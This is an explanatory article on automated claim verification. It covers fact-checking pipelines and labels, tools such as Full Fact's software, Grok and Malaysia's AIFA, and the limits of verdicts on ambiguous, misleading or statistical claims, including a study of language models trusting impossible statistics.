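# Automated claim verification in legal, policy and science-communication work: its risks, and why its verdicts should not decide alone

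## What is automated claim verification, and who uses it?

Automated claim verification is the use of software to judge whether a statement agrees with evidence. The software takes a claim, finds or receives evidence, and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Researchers also call it automated fact-checking, because the idea came from journalism, where organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States check public statements by hand. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a professional may need several hours or even days to check one claim.

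In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed splitting journalists' fact-checking into steps that language-processing software could handle one at a time. They had 106 claims. Four years later researchers had a collection of 185,445 claims, and by 2025 the public was sending chatbots more than a million fact-checking requests within a few months.

### From a claim to a verdict

Most systems follow the same sequence, or pipeline: they pick out a claim, retrieve evidence, reach a verdict and write a justification. Suppose somebody posts the sentence "2025 was the warmest year on record" in January 2026.

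The first step is to pick out the claim, since most of what people write is not worth checking or cannot be checked. Guo and colleagues describe two tests. The first is whether readily available evidence could settle the statement. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is a matter of taste. The second test is check-worthiness, meaning whether the public would want to know the answer. This is more subjective because it varies with the audience and the news. The sentence about 2025 passes both tests.

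Next, the system retrieves evidence. It may search the open web, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or a set of scientific abstracts, or only a document the user supplied. A good search for the climate claim would return the announcement by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. WMO compared eight temperature datasets. Six ranked 2025 as the third-warmest year, and two ranked it second. A poor search might return an article from early 2025 announcing a new record. That article would be about 2024, which The Star's *2025 among world's three hottest years on record, WMO says* (2026) lists as the warmest year, so the next stage would use evidence about the wrong year.

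Mistakes of this sort matter a good deal. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replaced the evidence their systems had retrieved with passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. (The general language models in that test were two versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the size of the gap may not hold for current models.)

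The system then compares the claim with the evidence. Researchers usually treat this step as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. No dataset ranks 2025 as the warmest year, so the verdict is "refuted". The verdict would be harder to reach if the post had called 2025 the second-warmest year, because two datasets would support that claim and six would contradict it. Some benchmarks, which are fixed sets of claims with known labels, add a fourth label, conflicting evidence, for such cases.

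The last step is to justify the verdict. For the climate claim, the justification might read, "All eight datasets rank 2025 second or third, so it was not the warmest year." Guo and colleagues regard a bare list of retrieved passages as a weak justification because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to the verdict. Some developers generate much longer justifications. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes a whole fact-checking article around a verdict, as long as one a professional might publish.

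Human fact-checkers do more than this. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used studies of newsrooms to describe nine stages of professional fact-checking, and found that automated pipelines largely lack two of them. One is restating the claim so that evidence can settle it. In the example, a person would define "warmest" as the highest global average surface temperature in a 176-year record before searching. The other is correcting a published verdict when the evidence changes, for example if a research group revises its temperature series.

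### The labels and the two kinds of error

The three usual labels take much of their present form from FEVER, the collection of 185,445 claims mentioned above. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences, alter many of them, and label each one against Wikipedia. "Supported" meant that the sentences selected as evidence gave strong reason to believe the claim, and "refuted" that they gave strong reason to believe it false. "Not enough information" meant that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim.

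Each label describes how a claim relates to a particular body of evidence. One claim was that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. To support it, an annotator needed two pages, one locating the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving that county's population rank. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit.

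A system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a true claim that the system marks as refuted, and a missed falsehood is a false claim that it marks as supported. The misleading article about 2024 would cause a missed falsehood if the system took it as support for the claim about 2025. If the post had correctly named 2024 as the warmest year, an older article naming 2023 could have caused a false alarm. A system may also abstain, giving no verdict, when its evidence is too weak. Abstaining is neither kind of error, but a system that abstains on every claim is useless.

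Missing a false claim and flagging a true one do different damage. A missed false claim can leave a wrong figure in a ministerial briefing, now marked as verified. A false alarm can lead an editor to cut a correct sentence, or a platform to take down an accurate post. Two systems that each get ten claims in a hundred wrong have the same accuracy score, even though one may have missed false claims and the other flagged true ones.

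Data from X, formerly Twitter, suggest that many of the claims people ask to have checked are true, so false alarms may not be rare. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines requests that users put to Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. Where Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on a post, it rated 51.4% of posts true. Some of these verdicts are surely wrong, but the share was similar, at 50.2%, when Wack and Warren used a second system, Perplexity, to judge a sample of the posts.

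### Four kinds of system and their users

Academic researchers produce the widest variety of systems, but these are probably the least used. Researchers train a model on a benchmark, or prompt an existing model, and compare scores. Usmanova and colleagues ran nine such models on four benchmarks. The models ranged from simple word-counting methods to the top two systems from a 2025 competition. One of the benchmarks, ClimateCheck, closely resembles the daily work of science communication because it pairs climate claims from social media with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts.

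Few people outside research rely on these models directly. Joseph, Chen and colleagues write in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) that systems for checking medical claims from start to finish "remain largely unused", despite growing interest. One reason may be that researchers have often built these systems for other researchers. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals and found that existing tools did not give them the explanations they needed. They also cite an earlier analysis, which found that only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

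Tools built for professional fact-checkers have been used more steadily, largely because they leave the verdict to people. The best-documented come from Full Fact, a British charity. Its software monitors newspapers, broadcasts, online video, social media and Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that the software labels each claim by type and speaker, then scores it for check-worthiness. When several members of Parliament repeated the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, the software found the repetitions, and Full Fact asked the members to correct the record.

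Full Fact counted 29 organisations in 14 countries using its tools in 2025. Its other figure, more than 45 organisations in 30 countries, appears to cover all users to date. Most users are fact-checkers, but PublicTechnology's *AI tool to help fact-check election claims* reports that charities and advocacy groups have also used the tool to follow misinformation in their own subjects. The tools mainly save time. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* describes a survey of Arab fact-checking organisations in which eight said they could extract claims in under an hour with the tools. Before, only one had typically spent less than an hour a day on monitoring.

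Most of the public now encounters automated claim verification through general chatbots with web search, which carry out the whole verification process and return a single reply. A user on X who doubts a post can write "@grok is this true?" beneath it and typically get an answer within seconds. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The replies often show little of the evidence behind them. In early 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no grounds.

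Developers can set up the same kind of model more cautiously. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one that drafts notes for Community Notes, the programme in which volunteers on X add context to misleading posts. The model's instructions require it to read the replies for signs that the post is a joke, to search for evidence for and against the post's claim, and to return nothing if the evidence is insufficient. Volunteers rate the notes before X displays any.

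Governments have begun to run chatbots too. Malaysia's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), launched AIFA (Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant) on 28 January 2025. The Star's *New chatbot Aifa launched to combat fake news* (2025) describes a WhatsApp service that let people check messages in English, Malay, Mandarin or Tamil before forwarding them. At launch it accepted only text. It had received 57,782 queries by late February, according to The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025). Jikur's *AIFA* (2026) reported that the regulator was still promoting it in June 2026.

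AIFA differs from Grok in its sources of evidence. It draws on official government sources such as Sebenarnya.my, the state's fact-checking portal, as Free Malaysia Today's *Combating scams and disinformation welcome new AI fact checker* (2025) explains. This may be a strength when checking a rumour about a bank scam, but when the claim is about the government, one party to the dispute supplies the evidence. A journalist quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025) warned that such a chatbot could reinforce official narratives or label legitimate criticism as fake news. MCMC also asks platforms to take content down, and made 19,546 such requests in 2024, before AIFA existed. These reports do not connect AIFA's answers to removals.

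Single-purpose checkers test one narrow kind of claim, usually a citation or a number, against one kind of record. In legal work, Quick Check, part of the Westlaw research service, can compare the quotations in a brief with the text of the cited cases. In science, a program called statcheck recalculates each p-value in a psychology paper from the figures printed beside it. Neither tool checks whether an argument is sound, so both can miss problems such as an accurate quotation that misleads or a correctly calculated p-value from a badly designed study.

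Some larger systems now also include narrow checks of this kind. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that writes a fact-checking article and then checks its own citations against the sources.

### What it means to use a verdict alone

Someone relies on a verdict alone when they act on it without examining the claim and its evidence. The action may be as small as not forwarding a WhatsApp message because AIFA labelled it false. Other examples are filing a brief because the citation checker showed no warning, or striking a figure from a policy paper because a chatbot's answer contradicted it.

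A person can take part in the process and still use the verdicts alone. An official does this by clicking "approve" on a list of verdicts without opening any of the sources. Someone who reads only the justification is usually doing the same, since the same system wrote it. Kekatos and colleagues point out that an explanation can sound reasonable without following from the evidence. The problem is easier to overlook when staff review only some of the verdicts. If an office sends every "refuted" claim to a member of staff and lets every "supported" one through, its staff will catch false alarms, but it is still using the "supported" verdicts alone and will let through every false claim the system marked "supported".

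At Full Fact, by contrast, people write all of the fact checks, and at least two senior colleagues review each one, according to its *How we use AI in our editorial work*. Researchers have mostly had something similar in mind, and Kekatos and colleagues describe the framing of the whole field as "assistive rather than autonomous". But this kind of review takes up the time that automation was supposed to save, while a chatbot answers in seconds without any human review. Can a lawyer, an official or a science writer safely use such a verdict alone, and if so, for which claims?

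## What does a verdict establish?

A verdict relates a claim to a particular body of evidence, so it can change when the evidence does. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, give the example of the claim "the legal drinking age is 18". The claim is "supported" by a page on British law and "refuted" by a page on American law, and neither verdict is a mistake.

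Whether the claim is true is a separate matter. The verdict will match the truth if the evidence is correct and complete enough, and if the claim has one clear meaning that the system has identified. Users can rarely tell from the label whether these conditions hold. As Kekatos and colleagues put it, "confident mistakes look exactly like the correct answers". They want systems to produce a "warrant", a separate record that others could check, showing which document settled the question and what would have changed the verdict.

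Human fact-checkers don't compare claims directly with the world either. An ethnography of American fact-checking organisations, cited by Kekatos and colleagues, found that checkers check whether a claim fits with sources they already accept. But a published human check shows the reader those sources and how the checker understood the claim, so the reader can disagree.

### Missing and one-sided evidence

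PolitiFact checked a false claim that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had written a document stating that vaccine production would spare the sharks, because nobody had a reason to. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false belief that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Most of the false claims that professionals check may be like this. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) took 100 misinformation claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that a text-based system could not handle, such as miscaptioned images. They then worked out how the fact-checkers had reached their rulings on the other 75. Only 20 rulings rested on evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 35 cases the fact-checkers went back to the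 claimant's source or reasoning and showed that it did not support the claim. In 14 they showed that the source was not credible (satire, for instance), in five they found no trusted evidence for the claim, and in one they relied on expert statements.

The claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 shows why this is hard to automate. The claim rested on a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't mention the claim, so readers can use it as evidence against the claim only if they know the claim came from it. A system that searches for passages resembling the claim can't detect that connection. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular because the system would have to identify the claim as a misreading before it could use the legislation to refute it.

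Their count describes how people refuted claims, so better models do not make it out of date. Their pessimism about software applies less to current chatbots, because it concerned systems that worked only from the wording of a claim. A chatbot with web search can open the original post, follow its links and read the bill, though it still can't find evidence that nobody has published.

Benchmarks can hide this problem by including evidence that appeared only after someone had checked the claim. In MultiFC, a large collection of real claims with search results attached, Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. They then read the search results for 100 claims where their automatic search had found no leak. For 40 of these, some of the evidence supported the false claim, and in 35 of the 40 it did so because it was itself misinformation.

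Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much evidence published after a claim improves accuracy, using Qwen3-14B, a moderately sized open model. On one benchmark, accuracy was 78.2% with only evidence published before the claim and 84.4% with later evidence included. They attribute about half of that gain to hindsight. The rest arose because removing the later pages left many claims with little dated evidence. On a second benchmark, which had few later pages, the difference was negligible.

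One policy example is the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it. On 27 May 2021 it allowed them again because the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention, although nobody had proved it. The evidence of April 2020 could not settle the question, and readers could not tell that from the label "false".

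Published fact-checks are a one-sided source. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' reach a verdict of true or mostly true. A system that relies on these articles will find much more material to refute claims than to confirm them.

### Evidence that is itself wrong

On 3 December 2025 *Nature* retracted "The economic commitment of climate change", a widely cited study that projected global economic losses. Kun.uz's *Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors* (2025) reports that the economic figures for Uzbekistan in 1995–1999 contained serious inconsistencies that skewed the global forecast.

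If an official had checked a sentence quoting that forecast in early 2025, the system would have found a peer-reviewed article in a leading journal and returned "supported", which was the right verdict on that evidence. Looking for a second source might not have helped, because that source could have relied on the same study. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group that advises central banks and financial supervisors on climate risk, had used the study's estimates in its own scenarios, as NGFS (2025) acknowledged on the day of the retraction.

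A verdict of "refuted" would also have been wrong after the retraction, which removed a reason to believe the forecast but did not show that losses would be small. The study's authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected their data and methods. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors planned to submit a new version.

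The same gap exists when someone alters a chart without leaving a trace, because a system can read the altered chart perfectly and still mislead its user.

### Ambiguous claims

The drinking-age claim comes from a dataset that its makers later revised and renamed AmbiFC. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues built it from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators rewrote the questions as statements, so the claims kept the vagueness of ordinary questions. Other annotators then judged each claim against separate sections of a Wikipedia article. For 15% of the roughly 11,000 claims, at least one section supported the claim and at least one refuted it, typically because the answer depended on place or time.

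Conflicting evidence is likely to be common in legal work, because a rule that holds in one jurisdiction or year may not hold in another. In a sample of 500 of the claims, 27% were about laws and expected behaviour. A system that reads both passages can report the conflict or ask which country the user means, but one that stops at the first good match will return a confident label for whichever country it found.

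Better retrieval does not solve this. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) points out that ambiguity can undermine the final step even when retrieval is perfect. It also notes that Vlachos and Riedel left ambiguous claims out of their original collection of 106. That was reasonable for a first attempt, but a system's score on such a collection is little evidence of how well it handles the ambiguous claims people meet at work.

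### True claims that mislead, and claims that mix fact with value

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post saying that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. Excess deaths may well have risen, but the study showed no causal link. A system that splits the post into parts could mark the rise "supported" and the causal link "refuted", but it would still need a verdict for the whole post. A post saying only that excess deaths rose after the vaccines arrived could pass the check and still leave readers with the same false belief.

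Leaving out context is a common way to mislead. In the data that Zhang and colleagues took from Community Notes, "missing context" was a reason for calling a post misleading in 22,615 instances, slightly more than the 20,918 for factual error. *What's Left Unsaid* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests for omissions directly, using news previews that mislead by what they leave out and the full stories as the reference.

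Other claims contain a judgement that no document can settle. One of the PolitiFact claims listed by Glockner and colleagues is that the Democratic health care plan "is a government takeover of our health programs". The plan's text can show who would pay for care and who would run it, but whether that amounts to a takeover depends partly on how much government involvement the reader thinks proper. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" endorses or rejects the description and the judgement together.

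*VEX-Bench* (2026) rates such material on a five-point scale of checkability, from pure opinion to text containing many separately falsifiable assertions. Such a scale could help sort claims before a system labels them. Professional fact-checkers do not always sort claims successfully themselves. Glockner and colleagues cite an analysis that judged 11% of the claims PolitiFact had checked to be uncheckable.

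Adding more labels has not solved the problem. According to Kekatos and colleagues, PolitiFact uses six ratings, other organisations use their own scales, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes that a label such as "half true" is ambiguous when a claim has several parts, because it does not show which parts are true. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed regarded most misinformation claims as neither true nor false. Some organisations, including Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica, publish a verdict of one or more sentences instead of a label.

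### Five clinical experts and twenty health claims

Joseph and colleagues tested whether experts working from the same evidence agree, as they should if the trouble lies only in the software. Five clinical experts assessed 20 health claims from Reddit, in three rounds of ten, five and five. For each claim, software retrieved ten abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. The experts judged how relevant each abstract was, then chose one of six labels for the claim as a whole: "Supports", "Partially Supports", "Inconclusive", "Partially Refutes", "Refutes" or "No Relevant Abstracts". They also wrote a paragraph explaining their choice, and could add a second label based on their own clinical knowledge.

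Agreement was low in the early rounds, so Joseph and colleagues improved the search, clarified the instructions and tried to screen out claims that no trial could test. They also spelled out the patient group, treatment and outcome in each claim. Even so, 20 of the 25 judgments in the final round were "No Relevant Abstracts". One patient with cystic fibrosis wondered whether the drug Trikafta was causing dandruff, which researchers are unlikely to test in a trial. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke. Relevant evidence may also have existed elsewhere, since the experts saw only ten abstracts per claim, all of them from trials.

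Joseph and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of pairs of judgments that matched, and Pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often people used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Joseph and colleagues considered about 0.5 a reasonable target, but they got 0.124 for the overall label in the final round.

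Kappa can be as low as 0.124 even when people mostly agree, if one label dominates. "No Relevant Abstracts" made up 80% of the judgments, so two judgments drawn at random would both carry that label 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Matches on the other labels bring Pₑ to about 66%. Joseph and colleagues do not name the version of kappa they used, but their counts reproduce 0.124 under Fleiss' kappa, a standard version for more than two raters, if 70% of pairs matched. Kappa is low because 70% is only slightly above the 66% expected by chance. If the experts had used all six labels equally often, the same 70% would have given a kappa of 0.64, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

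So the figure alone does not prove deep disagreement, though there was some. All five experts chose "No Relevant Abstracts" for three of the five claims, so every mismatch was in the other two. On the same calculation, only about a quarter of the pairs matched for those two claims. Two claims are far too few to generalise from, and Joseph and colleagues warn against overgeneralising.

The experts' written explanations are more informative than the kappa. In the second round, a patient with lupus reported being told that prednisone would reduce kidney inflammation. One expert thought the abstracts supported this, because prednisone had worked with another drug. A second chose "Partially Refutes", because kidney function seemed to decline on prednisone alone. A third found no relevant abstracts, because every group in the trials had taken prednisone, which left no comparison group. The three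 labels are incompatible, but the experts had noticed much the same thing about the trials. All three might have accepted the statement that the benefit appeared when patients took prednisone with another drug.

Joseph and colleagues often found that experts in group discussions accepted one another's explanations as valid but still disagreed about the label. The disagreement was partly about values. If a post implies that pineapple juice clears sinus trouble within days, one expert may see a small exaggeration and another a harmful falsehood.

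### A dialogue in place of a label

Joseph and colleagues conclude that a medical checker should hold a conversation, as a doctor does, instead of returning a label. Another patient in the study, who takes medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), wrote that herbs are "proven" to help with "regulating the cycle". The experts disagreed about what "regulating" meant. They also thought the patient was wrong to believe that the menstrual cycle was weakening the medication. A verdict of "supported" alone would have left that belief in place. In the proposed dialogue, the system would ask what the patient meant and address the mistaken premise. If it found no evidence, it would steer the patient towards a related question that research can answer, or abstain if it could not. It would present several expert views where experts differ.

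I would be slower and harder to run at scale, which Joseph and colleagues accept as the price of a more careful answer.

 

Joseph and colleagues have not built or tested such a system, and spotting a mistaken premise takes much of the expert knowledge that the system is supposed to supply. A dialogue also needs somebody who can say what the claim meant. A patient can do that, but a lawyer checking an opponent's brief usually cannot ask the opponent. Joseph and colleagues mention that the system could instead work through the possible readings itself and check each one, but the user would then have to choose between several answers.

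### Verdicts and the burden of proof

A court also decides on the evidence in front of it, which may be incomplete or wrong, but public legal rules settle in advance which side must prove a point and how firmly. In most civil cases in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the point is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence falls short, the side that had to prove the point loses. An acquittal therefore does not establish that the defendant was innocent, and lawyers do not read it that way.

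Verification systems have rules for doubtful cases too, but users seldom see them. Zhang and colleagues' system, CoVer, scores each piece of evidence for quality and adds up the scores for and against the claim. It labels the claim "refuted" if the totals tie, or if a further check finds the supporting evidence insufficient. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on the claim. Zhang and colleagues call this conservative, and it suits their data, where the question is whether a disputed post deserves support.

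*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) describes a system with the opposite default. It changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" unless at least one passage backs that verdict with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a search found no evidence either way, CoVer's rule would reject both the story about the sharks and a true report of a meeting that no newspaper had covered, while this system would leave both undecided.

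Professional fact-checkers also sometimes put the burden of proof on the claimant, as in the five cases where Glockner and colleagues found that a ruling rested on the lack of trusted support. The fact-checkers' articles say so when they do this. In court, the losing side can also challenge the evidence and often appeal. Someone who sees only the word "refuted" cannot tell whether a record contradicts the claim or the search found nothing.

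## How does verification fail on statistics?

A claim about a statistic can be hard to check even though some office has usually published the figure, because a sentence with a number in it makes several assertions at once. On 11 August 2025 Donald Trump said that Washington, D.C., had 41 homicides for every 100,000 residents, which he called the highest figure anywhere. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *ClaimDB*, point out that anyone can compare the first assertion with a file of crime incidents that the city's police publish. But a checker still has to decide which incidents count as homicides, which twelve months to use and what population to divide by, and has to notice that 41 is a rate, not a count. Checking the second assertion requires rates calculated in the same way for other cities. If a figure comes from a sample, the checker also has to consider how uncertain it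 is.

A mistake about any of these can make a claim wrong even when its number is genuine. Dividing a correct annual income evenly into fortnights, for example, may give the wrong figure for every fortnight. *Stats watchdog* (Markson, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the UK Statistics Authority called it "incorrect" to say that defence spending would increase by £270 billion over the parliament. That sum is roughly the country's total defence spending over four or five years. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statement* on planned care relays a warning not to add different hospital waiting lists together, since one patient can be on several.

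Software is good at arithmetic, but Kekatos and colleagues regard working out the intended measure as harder. Their example is "unemployment is falling". Before a system can calculate anything, it has to choose a period and either the first published figures or later revisions, because the claim specifies neither.

### A correct number in a misleading claim

In 2025 British ministers said that the National Health Service (NHS) in England had provided 3.6 million additional appointments in the government's first eight months. Helen Morgan, a Member of Parliament, wrote to the UK Statistics Authority to complain that the Health Secretary had called this a "massive increase". The Authority's chair, Chote (2025), replied in *Letter from Sir Robert Chote to Helen Morgan MP NHS appointment statistics*. The statistics regulator had verified the figure, which compared the eight months with the same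 months a year earlier. Chote declined to rule on "massive" because the word was a matter of political debate.

The government's figure for the rise in NHS appointments was right, but it was given without the trend. Full Fact's *New data reveals rise in NHS appointments hailed by government is smaller* describes data for earlier years, which the charity obtained through a Freedom of Information request. Appointments had risen by more the year before, so anyone who took the figure as a sign that the NHS was speeding up was mistaken. Full Fact added that hospitals were still doing more than before. The health department defended the claim with a different comparison, saying that officials had expected to cut 20,000 appointments a week for lack of money.

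A verification system would probably have returned "supported" when ministers first made the claim. As Chote noted, no figures from before July 2023 were public at the time, so even a perfect search would have found the 3.6 million figure but no earlier figure to compare it with. This is another case of missing evidence, even though the available evidence was official and accurate.

The 3.6 million figure is a correction. NHS England adjusts the comparison for the number of working days, and it had counted 20 in February 2024 instead of 21, missing the extra day in a leap year. It published the corrected figure after Full Fact pointed out the mistake, as the charity explains in *NHS England corrects working days error in hospital appointments calculation*. Until then, a system comparing the press release with NHS England's data would have found that they agreed, since both contained the error.

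Young (2025), in *Letter from Penny Young to Ministers*, reminded British ministers not to use analytical evidence misleadingly. A minister can breach that standard with a correct figure, so a system that only compares the figure with its source applies a weaker test.

### Impossible statistics in a group of sources

People tend to find a statement more believable when it contains a number, which *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) calls the Numeric-Truth Effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked for something similar in AI models by testing whether a model weighing several disagreeing sources notices that one cites statistics that cannot be right. They tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. None is among the newest models now.

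Each trial was a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for the same quantity and somebody asked the AI assistant for its best estimate. The quantity was the share of a company's customers who stayed with it, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley varied how the in-house analyst presented a figure. In some versions, the analyst gave only the figure. In others, the analyst also described a sensible method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In the rest, the analyst used technical jargon that did not suit the task.

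The impossible statistic in the investment scenario is the easiest to check by hand. The analyst reports that 75% of customers stayed, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. Such an interval shows how far the estimate might be off because it rests on a sample. If one drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a share p in a simple random sample of n accounts, the width is approximately:

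width = 2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the square root is about 0.0088 and the width about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about eight million accounts. In the valid version of the message, the interval was 72% to 78%, which is wider than the formula gives because the analyst had corrected for comparing several groups of customers.

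Recognizing the other two impossible statistics requires more specialist knowledge. The advertising analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions and reported a p-value of 0.00003, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the smallest p-value the method can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data. Both kinds of data are so noisy that Pradhan and Goley put the maximum correlation at about 0.75.

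When the six models received only the analyst's message and an instruction to review the statistics, all of them identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. Five caught the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of trials, but GPT-5.4 caught it in only 20%. No model caught the impossible p-value in more than 23% of trials. Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific flaw, because under this instruction the models also criticised every valid message.

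To measure how far the analyst swayed a model in the group chat, Pradhan and Goley used a source preference index (SPI):

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the model's estimate equals that average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure. In one trial the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was "suspicious" and that "something seems off". It then gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated 52% to 55%, which corresponds to an SPI between 0.82 and 0.91.

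Sonnet 4.5 at least noticed the problem, but in the investment scenario, the five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of trials. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more.

When the analyst disagreed with everybody else, impossible statistics had about 74% of the effect of valid ones, on average across the models and scenarios. A careful reader would have given the impossible statistics no credit. Describing a sensible method already raised the analyst's influence a good deal, and the 74% compares only the further rise from adding each kind of statistic. It does not measure how often the models believed the analyst.

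The effect of impossible statistics varied by scenario, which the average does not show. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence on a model's answer. In the investment scenario, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a 60% share when the message described the method without statistics, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with the impossible interval. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, so for these three models the impossible interval added almost nothing to the analyst's influence. In the other two scenarios, impossible statistics generally gave the analyst at least as much influence as valid ones. This is hardly surprising for the p-value, since the models rarely recognised that flaw even when they saw it alone. The correlation is the clearest case of a model failing to use what it can detect. Opus 4.5 caught the impossible correlation in 96% of trials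 in isolation, but in the chat it gave the analyst an 84% share with that correlation and 75% with the valid one.

### Why instructions to check did not solve it

Pradhan and Goley then tested three instructions meant to make the models more careful. The first, a general instruction to evaluate all sources critically, changed little. The second told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of the exact tests to apply, such as whether an interval was too narrow. The checklist was deliberately unrealistic, because its writer has to know the flaw in advance. The table gives the SPI with no added instruction, with the instruction to verify, and with the checklist.

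| Model | Impossible: none | Impossible: verify | Impossible: checklist | Valid: none | Valid: verify | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
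| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced "blanket skepticism", because every model that came to trust impossible statistics less also came to trust valid ones less. This conclusion is mostly fair for the instruction to verify, the one a real user might write. Sonnet 4.5's trust fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones. Opus 4.5 is an exception, as its trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. The conclusion seems too strong for the checklist, which widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. GPT-5.4 lost little of its trust in valid statistics under the checklist. Three models came to trust valid statistics more, though two of them also came to trust impossible ones more.

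Pradhan and Goley base their explanation for the general suspicion on the internal activity of the two open models. They trained simple classifiers on this activity to see what information it contained. When a model read the analyst's message alone, a classifier trained on one scenario could usually separate valid from impossible numbers in another, with an average score of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. In the group chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Classifiers could still detect whether the method sounded appropriate, scoring 0.83 and 0.92. If this explanation is right, a model reading the chat has a usable signal for whether the analysis sounds proper but not for whether the numbers are possible, so an instruction to be sceptical can do little except lower its trust in analysis generally. Pradhan and Goley could not examine the closed models in this way, and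 they accept that the missing signal may survive in a form their classifiers could not detect.

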